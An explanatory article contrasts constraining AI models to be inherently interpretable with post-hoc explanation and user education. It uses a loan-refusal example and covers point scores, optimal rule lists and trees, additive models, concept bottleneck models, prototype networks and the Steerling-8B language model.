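# Restricting how an AI model decides versus explaining its outputs to users

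## Two meanings of making an AI decision explainable

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The name covers two quite different approaches. Some researchers build systems that can only decide in ways a person can follow. Others leave the system as it is and help users understand it, either by explaining each output afterwards or by teaching them how the system behaves.

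For example, a woman applies for a loan. Her file shows a recent missed payment and card balances at 80% of her limit. The lender runs the file through a computer model, which outputs "refuse", and she asks why.

Suppose the lender uses a model whose steps anyone can read, with a few conditions for refusal. One of them (the numbers are invented) is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the last six months and owes more than 75% of her card limit. The applicant meets both parts, so that condition is the reason for her refusal. A clerk can check it against her file by hand and see that it would no longer apply if she paid her balances down to 70% of the limit. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a lending model of this kind. Such a model may contain hundreds of conditions, but the explanation for a refusal can still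 be short because meeting any one of them is enough.

The lender might instead use a model too complicated to read, such as one that adds up the votes of several thousand small decision trees. The staff can't trace the refusal through it, but they can run a second program on the result, which might report that the missed payment accounted for most of the refusal and the card balances for most of the rest. The lender can also train the people who handle refusals to know what information goes into the model, which applicants it tends to misjudge and when to pass a file to a human underwriter. The applicant gets an answer either way, and the two answers may read the same. But the readable condition is the step that produced her refusal, while the second program's report describes a process nobody has followed, and it may be wrong.

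### Models, features and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is a set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the function's value is the prediction. For the lender, $x$ is the applicant's file. Each item in the file that the model uses is a feature, such as the missed payment or the card balances.

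Training sets the parameters $\theta$. The lender takes records of past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, and software adjusts $\theta$ until the predictions fit those outcomes well. The parameters then stay fixed, and the lender applies the same function to every new applicant.

A model need not be hard to understand. Gambhir and colleagues count Newton's law of gravity as a model, and argue that learned models differ from such classical ones only in size. Credit scoring has long used small models. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. FICO's features include debt ratio and the number of late payments.

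A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. According to Rudin, this may be because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The first reason usually applies to deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple calculating units.

Complexity and secrecy can occur separately. If a model is complicated but public, outsiders know which features it uses and the form of its function, and they can take it apart and experiment with it. If it is simple but secret, they may not even be able to submit test cases. Rudin's example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand the model if the company published it. She also points out that a secret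 model is easy to reverse-engineer if it is simple enough, which gives a vendor a reason to make it complicated.

Complexity and secrecy also need different remedies. Constraining a model reduces its complexity, but this helps outsiders only if somebody also discloses the model. If a lender replaces thousands of decision trees with a handful of conditions but keeps those conditions secret, its staff can understand the model, but the applicant is no better off. Publishing every parameter of a large neural network would end the secrecy, but it would leave her with millions of numbers she couldn't interpret.

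### IBM's account, and its example

IBM's introductory page *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) includes a short version of this distinction. Besides prediction accuracy, it lists two methods that correspond fairly well to the lender's options. The first, "traceability", can be achieved, for example, by "limiting the way decisions can be made" and narrowing the scope of the rules and features. The second, "decision understanding", concerns what IBM calls the human factor. According to IBM, many people distrust AI, and an organisation addresses this by educating the team that works with it.

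IBM illustrates traceability with DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT does not restrict how a model decides. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced it as a way of scoring how much each input feature contributed to a neural network's output, relative to a reference input that the user chooses. Developers first train a network in whatever form they like. DeepLIFT runs after the network has produced a prediction, in a single backward pass, and leaves every parameter unchanged. If the lender applied it to the refused applicant, the staff might learn something about the role of the missed payment, but the network would refuse her by the same computation whether or not they used it.

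DeepLIFT is therefore a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate step explains the model's output after training. The rest of IBM's page does little to separate the categories. Its example under prediction accuracy is LIME, which is another post-hoc method and not a measure of accuracy. IBM later writes that explainable AI looks at results after the system has computed them, which doesn't obviously include limiting how the system computes them.

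A bank that followed the page and installed DeepLIFT might wrongly tell a regulator, in good faith, that it had limited how its model decides. The readable refusal conditions in the loan case would justify that statement. A requirement that predicted risk never falls as the number of missed payments rises would also justify it, though more weakly. Rudin describes a spectrum that runs from models with light constraints of this kind to models in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to one another.

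### Constraining, explaining, educating

"Explaining AI" can refer to constraining a model, explaining one of its outputs, or educating a person. Constraining a model changes the model itself, before or during training, and affects every decision it later makes. Explaining an output produces a sentence or chart about one decision and leaves the model unchanged. Educating a person gives them knowledge they can use in later cases, including those that come with no explanation.

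DARPA, the American defence research agency, drew similar lines when it planned a large programme on the subject. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective contractors, Gunning (2016) listed explainable models, the explanation interface and the psychology of explanation as separate parts of the work. The psychological part was research into what users need from an explanation, not training for them. DARPA also treated the explanation as separable from the system when it designed the programme's tests. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe evaluations in which people would do the same task with explanations, with partial explanations, with none, and with a conventional system that offered no explanations.

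Constraining a model is separate from educating its users, so an organisation can do both, either or neither. The lender does neither if it runs its thousands of decision trees and leaves the refusals to an untrained call-centre clerk who sees one word on a screen. The clerk can only repeat that word. A printout from a post-hoc method would give him more to read out, but he could not tell whether to believe it.

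Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues noticed that their unconstrained neural network for chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine and is not part of the patient's anatomy. A hospital could leave such a network unchanged and teach its radiologists about the fault, so that they discount the output on images from portable machines. The radiologists would make better use of the network, even though it would be no more readable than before. But they would know only about the faults that somebody had already found.

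MYCIN, an early medical program, is a decades-old example of the opposite combination, a readable model with an unprepared user. It diagnosed infections and recommended drugs by applying if-then rules that specialists had supplied. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question it. When the program prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, including which conditions it had already established and which were still open. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. People wrote these rules by hand, so there was no learning procedure to constrain, but the result was about as readable as a decision system gets.

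Clancey and his colleagues then built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from the same rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey found it surprising "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student". One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. Any student can read the rule, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug deposits in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. A student who doesn't know this can follow the rule but can't judge when an exception might be worth making.

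The lender could also have both readable refusal conditions and an underwriter who has studied them. She can see that the conditions include a missed payment but not the reason for it. If the bank itself had lost the payment, she would know that the model could not have taken this into account and that it was up to her to correct the decision. The clerk who sees only one word on his screen might hear the same story from the applicant and not know whether the model had already allowed for it.

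### What the words mean, and where the dispute came from

Papers use the same word in incompatible ways. Lipton observed in 2016 that authors called their models interpretable without defining the term. He found that it covered both transparency, meaning how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, meaning what else a person can learn from it. He also warned against assuming that familiar kinds of model are transparent. A strict test of transparency is whether a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time, and a very long list of rules may do worse on that test than a compact neural network.

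Rudin says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys known structure in its field. She uses "explaining" to mean building a second model to imitate a black box. She thinks "explanation" is a misleading name for this and would rather call many of the results summaries of predictions. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for the link between that structure and existing scientific knowledge. In their usage, researchers can pursue either one by design or after training, but a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable. Calling a model "explainable but not interpretable" is therefore ordinary in Rudin's usage but close to a contradiction in theirs.

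From here on, a constrained model is one whose form or training is restricted so that a person can follow how it decides. "Inherently interpretable" means the same thing. Following Lipton's warning, a restriction does not count if people still cannot follow the model. User education means teaching people how a model works, where it fails and when to rely on it, rather than explaining a single output. "Explainable" on its own is a loose term for the whole subject.

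MYCIN belongs to the first period of explainable AI, when systems worked mostly by explicit logic and could print a trace of their inferences. Gunning and Aha write that these systems fell short of what users needed to understand them and were too brittle for real-world problems. The learned models that replaced them performed better but were opaque. DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme supported both constrained models and post-hoc methods, along with changes to deep networks that would make their internal features easier to explain. Its 2016 announcement included a chart showing the most accurate methods as the least explainable. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data. She disputed that high-stakes decisions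 need black boxes for accuracy, and urged policymakers not to accept them until someone had seriously tried to build an interpretable model. As evidence, she cited a 2018 FICO competition that instructed entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

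## Small models whose every step can be read

MYCIN's rules were readable because specialists wrote them by hand. Researchers can now use data to produce models that look just as handmade. They choose the model's form in advance, such as a short list of if-then rules, and software searches for the model of that form that performs best on past cases.

Rudin writes the search as an optimisation problem:

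$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] \; + \; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the allowed class of models. The first part is the model $f$'s error rate, the share of $n$ past cases it gets wrong. The second part is a penalty on size, such as the number of rules in a list or end points in a tree, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. At $\lambda = 0.01$, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point, which for a lender with 10,000 past loans means predicting at least 100 more of them correctly.

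Suppose the lender has a list of three rules that gets 20% of past loans wrong and a list of ten rules that gets 16% wrong. At $\lambda = 0.01$ their totals are 0.23 and 0.26, so the shorter list is better, but at $\lambda = 0.005$ the totals are 0.215 and 0.21, so the longer list is. The data don't determine the right penalty, so someone at the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list.

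### Point scores

A point score gives each feature a small whole number of points. The user adds them up and looks up the total. Doctors have used such scores for decades, and panels of experts wrote many of them. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of a stroke by giving two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced RiskSLIM, a method that finds the features and the points from data. Its objective is a variant of the general one:

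$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i \, w \cdot x_i}\right) \; + \; C_0 \, \lVert w \rVert_0$$

The vector $w$ holds the points, which must be whole numbers in a small range such as −5 to 5, and a starting value, which the penalty excludes. The outcome $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of features with nonzero points. The logarithm replaces the plain count of mistakes with a measure that gives more weight to confident mistakes than to narrow ones. This favours scores whose totals correspond to realistic probabilities. Users can also add their own requirements to the search, such as a limit of ten features.

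Hospitals use a score from this method, called 2HELPS2B, to estimate whether a critically ill patient will have a seizure. In Rudin's slides it has six items, most of them patterns in a recording of the patient's brain waves. Five are worth one point and the sixth, brief rhythmic discharges, is worth two. A doctor only has to add up the points and look up the risk in a table, where a total of 3 means 50%, 4 means 73.1% and 5 means 88.1%. These percentages come from the logistic formula, in which each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

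An easier way to get whole numbers is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. But if three features each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero and drop out of the model, although together they would have added 1.2. Ustun and Rudin warn that rounding can also spoil a score's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match how often the event happens.

### The loan refusal, in points

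Now suppose that the lender uses this score, with invented numbers, and refuses anyone with 4 or more points:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 3 |
| Card balances above 60% of the limit | 2 |
| Credit history under 4 years | 1 |

The applicant's credit history goes back six years. With her missed payment and high balances, she has 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 points, so the lender rejects her application.

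The lender refused her because of the missed payment and her card balances together. If she pays her cards down to 60% of the limit or less, her total falls by 2 points to 3, and the lender accepts her. Paying them down to 70% would make no difference. If she can show that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, her total is 2 and the refusal was wrong. She can check all of this by hand, using the same table the lender used to refuse her.

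The table also shows how the lender treats everyone else. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant. Three of the eight get 4 points or more, and all three have a recent missed payment. Someone with high balances and a short history has only 3 points, so they get the loan. A credit officer who thinks that is too lenient can object before the lender uses the score.

But the remedy could change her score without necessarily changing her risk of default. If the applicant borrowed from her brother to pay off the cards, her points would fall from 5 to 3 while she owed as much as before. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) points out in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that a readable model shows only which correlations it uses. To predict how a change would affect her risk of default, the lender would need a model of what causes what.

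### A whole model in four lines

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The user starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list for a given objective. They ran it on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. This is one of the models it produced, in full:

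1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

On these records the CORELS lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool.

A reader can find something odd in this list in about a minute. It predicts re-arrest for a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at 21. A judge who noticed this could decide how much weight to give the prediction. She could also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so it is up to her whether to consider it.

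The exact rules depend somewhat on the data. Angelino and colleagues refitted the list ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. About seven of the lists had three rules before the default, much like those above, and the others had a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors.

### Searching without trying everything

For the Florida data, CORELS started from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are $5.0 \times 10^{20}$ ways to arrange up to ten of them in a list. Angelino and colleagues estimate that a laptop would need 21 million years to try every list. CORELS evaluated 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds and proved that no better list existed than the one it found.

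Mistakes at the top of a list are permanent, because once a rule has applied to a person, no later rule affects her. Suppose $\lambda = 0.01$ and the first three rules of an unfinished list already misclassify 22% of the cases. The finished list will have a total of at least 0.22 + 0.03 = 0.25, whatever rules are added. If the program has already found a complete list with a total of 0.24, it can discard every list that begins with those three rules, which may be billions of lists, without checking them. Computer scientists call this method branch and bound.

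Other bounds remove more candidates. A rule that applies to less than a fraction $\lambda$ of the cases can't reduce the error enough to offset its own penalty. Where two people have identical records and different outcomes, any model must get one of them wrong, so the program can count that mistake in advance. This second bound was crucial for the Florida data. When Angelino and colleagues switched it off, the program ran out of memory after running more than 180 times as long as it had with the bound on.

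CORELS typically found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of its time proving that it was the best. When a short list predicts badly, the fault might lie in the search or in the decision to allow only short lists. The proof rules out the search, because it shows that no list built from the same conditions would have done better on the training records under the same objective. It doesn't guarantee that the list will do well on new cases.

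A point score needs a different kind of bound. With 20 features and 11 possible point values for each, there are about $7 \times 10^{20}$ scores to choose from. RiskSLIM gets its bound from the shape of its error term, which is a bowl when the points can take any value. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one place never rises above it, so many such planes together give a lower bound on the error that is quick to compute. RiskSLIM then divides the possible scores into regions and discards any region whose lower bound is higher than the total of the best score found so far.

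The search for such a model can be slow. Ustun and Rudin tried an older search method on an artificial data set with 50,000 records and 20 features. It stalled at the 86th round, and after six hours its best score was still poor. Their own version came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached it in just under four hours. They report that many real data sets take only minutes.

Decision trees are harder still, because there are far more possible trees than rule lists. A tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no splits until it reaches a prediction, and every rule list is a tree with a simple shape. Since the 1980s most software has built trees greedily, choosing the best first split, then the best split within each branch, without revising earlier splits. This can miss patterns that only appear after two splits. Suppose borrowers tend to default when their repayment falls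 due just before payday. The repayment date alone may predict nothing, and neither may the payday, so neither would stand out as a first split. Rudin says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the tree with the smallest sum of error and $\lambda$ times the number of leaves. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every data set. Features with many values make the search especially difficult. If a lender's records contain 5,000 different incomes, there are 4,999 places to split on income alone. Some programs skip any split between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a small data set on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable accuracy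 from 93.5% to 92.2%.

GOSDT saves time by reusing its solutions to subproblems. Splitting borrowers by missed payments and then by balances produces the same final groups as splitting them in the opposite order. The program identifies each subproblem by the records in it, so it computes the best subtree for a group only once.

*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version that also uses guesses from a more complicated model to speed up the search. In one comparison that model was an ensemble of 40 one-split trees, which is harder to read than the single tree it helped to find. Large data sets remain difficult, and *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) is a recent attempt to handle them.

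### One curve per feature

The model that won the FICO Recognition Prize was neither a list nor a tree. According to Rudin it was an additive model, which restricts how features combine and need not be small. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, an additive model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Each function $f_j$ can take any shape that fits the data, but it depends on a single feature, so anyone can plot it. A lender could print a curve for each feature, such as card balances or length of credit history. To score an applicant, staff would read one value off each curve and add the values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

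The classic way to fit the curves is with smooth functions and a penalty on how much they bend. The explainable boosting machine, developed by Rich Caruana and colleagues at Microsoft, uses small decision trees instead. The software fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only one feature, then adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through all of them thousands of times.

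This produces thousands of trees, just like the unreadable model that the lender might have used at the start, but here each tree uses only one feature. All the trees for card balances therefore add up to a single curve, and the software can discard the trees. If each tree mixed several features, the trees would not add up to a separate curve for each feature.

The restriction is a drawback when features interact. If high balances are dangerous only for people with a short history, a curve for balances alone cannot show that. Explainable boosting machines can include a few pairs of features, each shown as a coloured grid. Zapata Gonzalez notes that additive models become hard to interpret once they contain interactions.

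### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable curves comes from a medical case that Caruana and his colleagues published in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of their models was a set of rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

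The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia matched the records, even though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than the others. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent them home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

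The researchers had also trained a neural network on the same records. It was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients. They could probably have corrected the known problem with asthma, but they were more worried about similar errors that nobody had found, because they couldn't read the network to look for them.

Caruana and his colleagues later fitted an additive model that included some pairs of features to these records. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a graph. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" has two levels, and the level was lower for patients with asthma. A doctor who sees that graph can set the effect to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing any other curve. Deleting asthma from the records before training would have been less safe, because the model could then have picked up much the same effect from related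 features, such as an inhaler prescription, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

I think of the graph as necessary here but insufficient.

 Nothing in it marks the asthma effect as a mistake, and somebody without medical knowledge might have taken it for a discovery.

### Monotonic constraints

Doctors could also have ruled out the asthma effect before training by requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk. This is called a monotonic constraint. It fixes the direction of a feature's effect, but the model still learns the size from the data.

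A lender might want a monotonic constraint on missed payments, which forces predicted risk to stay level or rise as missed payments increase. Without it, predicted risk could dip at four missed payments if the lender's records contain very few people with exactly four and most of them happened to repay. The model would then rate an applicant with three missed payments as less risky if they missed another.

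How software enforces this depends on the model. In a point score or a logistic regression, it only has to forbid negative weights for that feature. In a tree, it can reject any split that would give people with more missed payments a lower risk, and limit later splits so that they don't undo the ordering. A model with thousands of trees can also satisfy the constraint exactly, because a sum of functions that never decrease never decreases either.

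That makes monotonic constraints easy to adopt, but they reveal little about any one decision. The refused applicant would know that her missed payment hadn't helped her, but not whether it had affected the decision or how far she had to pay down her cards. The constraint also covers only errors that somebody anticipated, whereas the asthma graph could show a doctor an error she wasn't looking for.

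### Readable forms that nobody can read

A tree with 4,096 leaves may be only twelve splits deep, so a refused applicant could get a reason with twelve conditions, which is tedious but possible to check. But nobody could go through all 4,096 leaves to establish whom the lender never refuses, as the credit officer did with the eight kinds of applicant. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

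Linear models can grow in the same way. Angelino and colleagues describe earlier work by Goel and colleagues on police stops in New York, which began with a linear model, a regression on 7,705 variables that predicted whether officers would find a weapon. Goel and colleagues cut it to 98 variables and then to three, with weights of 3, 1 and 1, so that an officer could use it on the street.

A model with hundreds of features is hard to read because it is long and because many of the features will be correlated. When features are correlated, a reader can see each weight but can't understand it without the others. Suppose a lender's model scores risk using card balances for this month and last month, which are nearly equal for most people. Weights of +5 and −4 then give almost the same predictions as weights of +1 and 0. A reader who saw the first pair would conclude that a high balance last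 month counts in an applicant's favour. Retraining on slightly different records might reverse the signs.

Even a very short model can be impossible for applicants to follow. Suppose the lender buys a "segment index" from a data broker and refuses anyone whose index is above 0.7. This model has one rule and one feature, so its size penalty is about as low as possible. The applicant can confirm that her index is 0.8, but she doesn't know what it measures, whether it is correct or how to change it. With the point score, she could understand the decision, check it and find a remedy only because she knew what a missed payment and a card balance were. Promising customers a decision tree or a point score therefore doesn't guarantee them a model they can follow.

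## Neural networks built to decide through readable parts

A single pixel in an X-ray is harder to interpret than a missed payment. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176 brightness values, and a rule such as "if pixel 30,112 is brighter than 0.6, predict arthritis" would mean as little to a doctor as the data broker's segment index meant to the loan applicant. The same pixel can show bone in one image and background in the next, depending on the knee's position. Single words carry more meaning than pixels, but they still depend on context. "Spur" can mean a bony growth in a radiologist's report and a riding tool in a letter about horses, and a "no" a few words earlier can negate either.

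Researchers who want a readable model for images or text tend to let a neural network process the raw input in whatever way works, then require the model to decide using intermediate features that people have names or pictures for.

### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea of this kind. Its example is a model that grades the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray. A first network, $g$, takes the image $x$ and estimates ten things that radiologists already look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. These ten named values form the layer called the concept bottleneck. A second, much smaller part, $f$, predicts the grade from them. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so the image can affect the grade only through the ten estimates.

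To train the model, developers need images that experts have labelled twice, once with the grade $y$ and once with the true concepts $c$. Training then minimises two losses together:

$$\sum_{i} \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first loss is the error in the grade, and the second is the error in the concepts. Here $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the grade, and is unrelated to the size penalty for rule lists. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose ten values have medical names but need not mean anything medical.

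Koh and colleagues call this joint training and compare it with two alternatives. In sequential training, developers train $g$ first and then train $f$ on the outputs of $g$. In independent training, they train $f$ on the experts' true concept values, and $f$ receives the outputs of $g$ only once the model is in use.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 of a grade for the joint and sequential versions and 0.441 for an unrestricted network. The other task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The unrestricted network got 17.5% of these photographs wrong, the joint bottleneck 19.9% and the independent one 24.0%.

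The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept. Suppose the model reports a bone spur, but the radiologist can see that it's a smudge on the film. She sets that value to "absent", $f$ runs again, and she sees whether the supposed spur affected the grade. In the knee experiment, replacing two of the ten estimates with the true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by copying in the recorded values, without involving a radiologist, and a real one would sometimes change a value that was right. A correction also shows only how the model responds, not what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

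The design restricts the route to the decision, but $g$ remains as opaque as any other image network, and $f$ doesn't have to be readable either. For the birds, $f$ was a weighted sum, which anyone can inspect. For the knees, it was a small three-layer neural network, so a doctor could see ten inputs and one output but no formula connecting them. Koh and colleagues found that correcting the concepts helped less when they replaced this network with a weighted sum, and they could not explain why.

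The concepts also have to be defined before training. Radiologists have an agreed list for knees, but experts need time to apply it to thousands of images. In return, the model may need fewer images. With about a quarter of the X-rays, the sequential version performed as well as the unrestricted network did with all of them. Good concepts can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant cues. To test this, the researchers pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The joint bottleneck still misidentified 48.2% of the birds, compared with 62.7% for the unrestricted network.

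### Concept leakage

Suppose a patient's weight helps predict how severe her arthritis is, and the network can estimate weight from the soft tissue around the knee. Weight isn't one of the ten concepts, but the value for "bone spur" can be any number between 0 and 1. Joint training might therefore produce 0.71 for heavier patients with a probable spur and 0.69 for lighter ones, with $f$ learning to treat the two values differently. The radiologist reads both as "probably a bone spur" and can't see that the difference between them reflects weight.

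This is concept leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. A concept's value carries information that its name does not describe, which undermines the explanation. Leakage also undermines corrections, because a radiologist who overwrites 0.71 with 1 unknowingly deletes the hidden information about weight. Koh and colleagues had already found a similar problem. When they set $\lambda$ too low on the knee task, giving the model the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse, because $f$ had learned to use values that no longer matched the concepts' names.

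The most direct remedy is to make $g$ output only 0 or 1 for each concept, which leaves no decimal places to carry extra information. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in which rounding the concepts prevents leakage but makes the predictions less accurate. Another remedy is independent training, in which $f$ sees only true concept values and so can't learn to use extra information in $g$'s outputs. It was also less accurate than joint training on the birds, though some of joint training's advantage there may well have come from leakage.

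At least part of that lost accuracy comes from what the chosen concepts leave out, rather than from a fault in the remedy. If weight does matter for arthritis, adding it as an eleventh concept might be a better response.

### Prototypes

Prototype networks replace the named concepts with stored examples, because some features are easier to point to than to name. A birdwatcher may recognise a sparrow by a patch of its head that she would struggle to describe, and a list of 112 attributes might not include it. The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019.

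ProtoPNet runs a photograph through an ordinary image network, which turns each region of the picture into a list of numbers. It also keeps a set of prototypes for each species, each of which is the list of numbers for one region of one training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how close each prototype is to the best-matching region and converts that distance into a similarity score. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In an invented example, if the head scores 3.0 with a weight of 1.2 and the wing scores 2.0 with a weight of 0.7, the sparrow's total is 3.6 + 1.4 = 5.0.

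The user sees the regions side by side with their scores, and nobody has to label any attributes. The last step is as readable as a point score, but the restriction covers only that step. A network that nobody has interpreted produces the lists of numbers being compared, and "similar" means only that two lists are close.

The main objection is that the network can treat two regions as similar when they don't look alike to a person. The screen may show two dark wings side by side, and a user will assume that they matched because of their colour. The match might instead rest on texture, or on blur from the camera's file compression. A pair that looks unrelated at least warns the user, so a pair that looks convincing for the wrong reason is more worrying. Developers can reduce the problem by having experts mark the relevant part of each training image and penalising prototypes that respond elsewhere.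 This controls which part of the image a prototype responds to, but the prototype can still respond to blur in that part.

### Steerling-8B

A language model has no equivalent of the radiologist's list, and it has to write about so many subjects that ten concepts, or even 112, would be too few. Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, built its language model Steerling-8B around a list of more than 33,000 concepts. The company released the model in February 2026 (Çelebi, 2026) and described it in full in August. Unless another source is named, the results below come from Guide Labs itself.

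Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company made the list. A language model read 6.6 million documents in short chunks and gave each chunk free-form tags, about 500 million in all. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, and a few describe tone or references to demographic groups. A smaller program then labelled the whole training text, some 11 billion chunks, with concepts from the list. These labels are rougher than a radiologist's. A language model acting as judge rated how relevant the concepts were to their chunks, giving an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

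Like other language models, Steerling writes by giving every possible token, which is a word or part of a word, a score called a logit. Most of the model is a standard kind of network, a transformer, which condenses the text around a position into a list of numbers $h$. In an ordinary model $h$ goes straight to the output layer. Steerling first splits it into a sum of three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

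Each named concept has a fixed direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which is how strongly the concept is present at a given point in the text. The roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts work the same way, except that training finds them without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of any token $y$ splits up in the same way:

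$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's list of numbers for that token. Suppose, with invented figures, that Steerling is completing a sentence about a sore knee and gives "arthritis" a score of 4.0. One concept, "joint diseases", contributes 1.6, another contributes 1.0 and the residual contributes 1.4. The split is exact, and 1.4 of 4.0, or 35%, is unexplained. If the second concept is one of the unnamed ones, a reader has a name for only 1.6 of the 4.0, or 40%.

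In the finished model, the residual accounts for about 12% of the score on average. Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the three parts and find that named and unnamed concepts together make up 87.6% of the total. They do not split that figure between the two kinds of concept, so readers can't tell how much of a typical prediction a person could name.

The three parts always add up to $h$ because the residual is defined as $h$ minus the other two. This would be true of any language model and any list of concepts, however badly chosen, so the exact sum means less than it may appear to. The restriction comes from training, which pushes the activations towards the labels and the residual towards zero, and randomly switches the residual off so that the model can't depend on it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that without this pressure the split would be exact but uninformative.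 Their training also guards against leakage by often feeding the true concept labels forward in place of the model's estimates.

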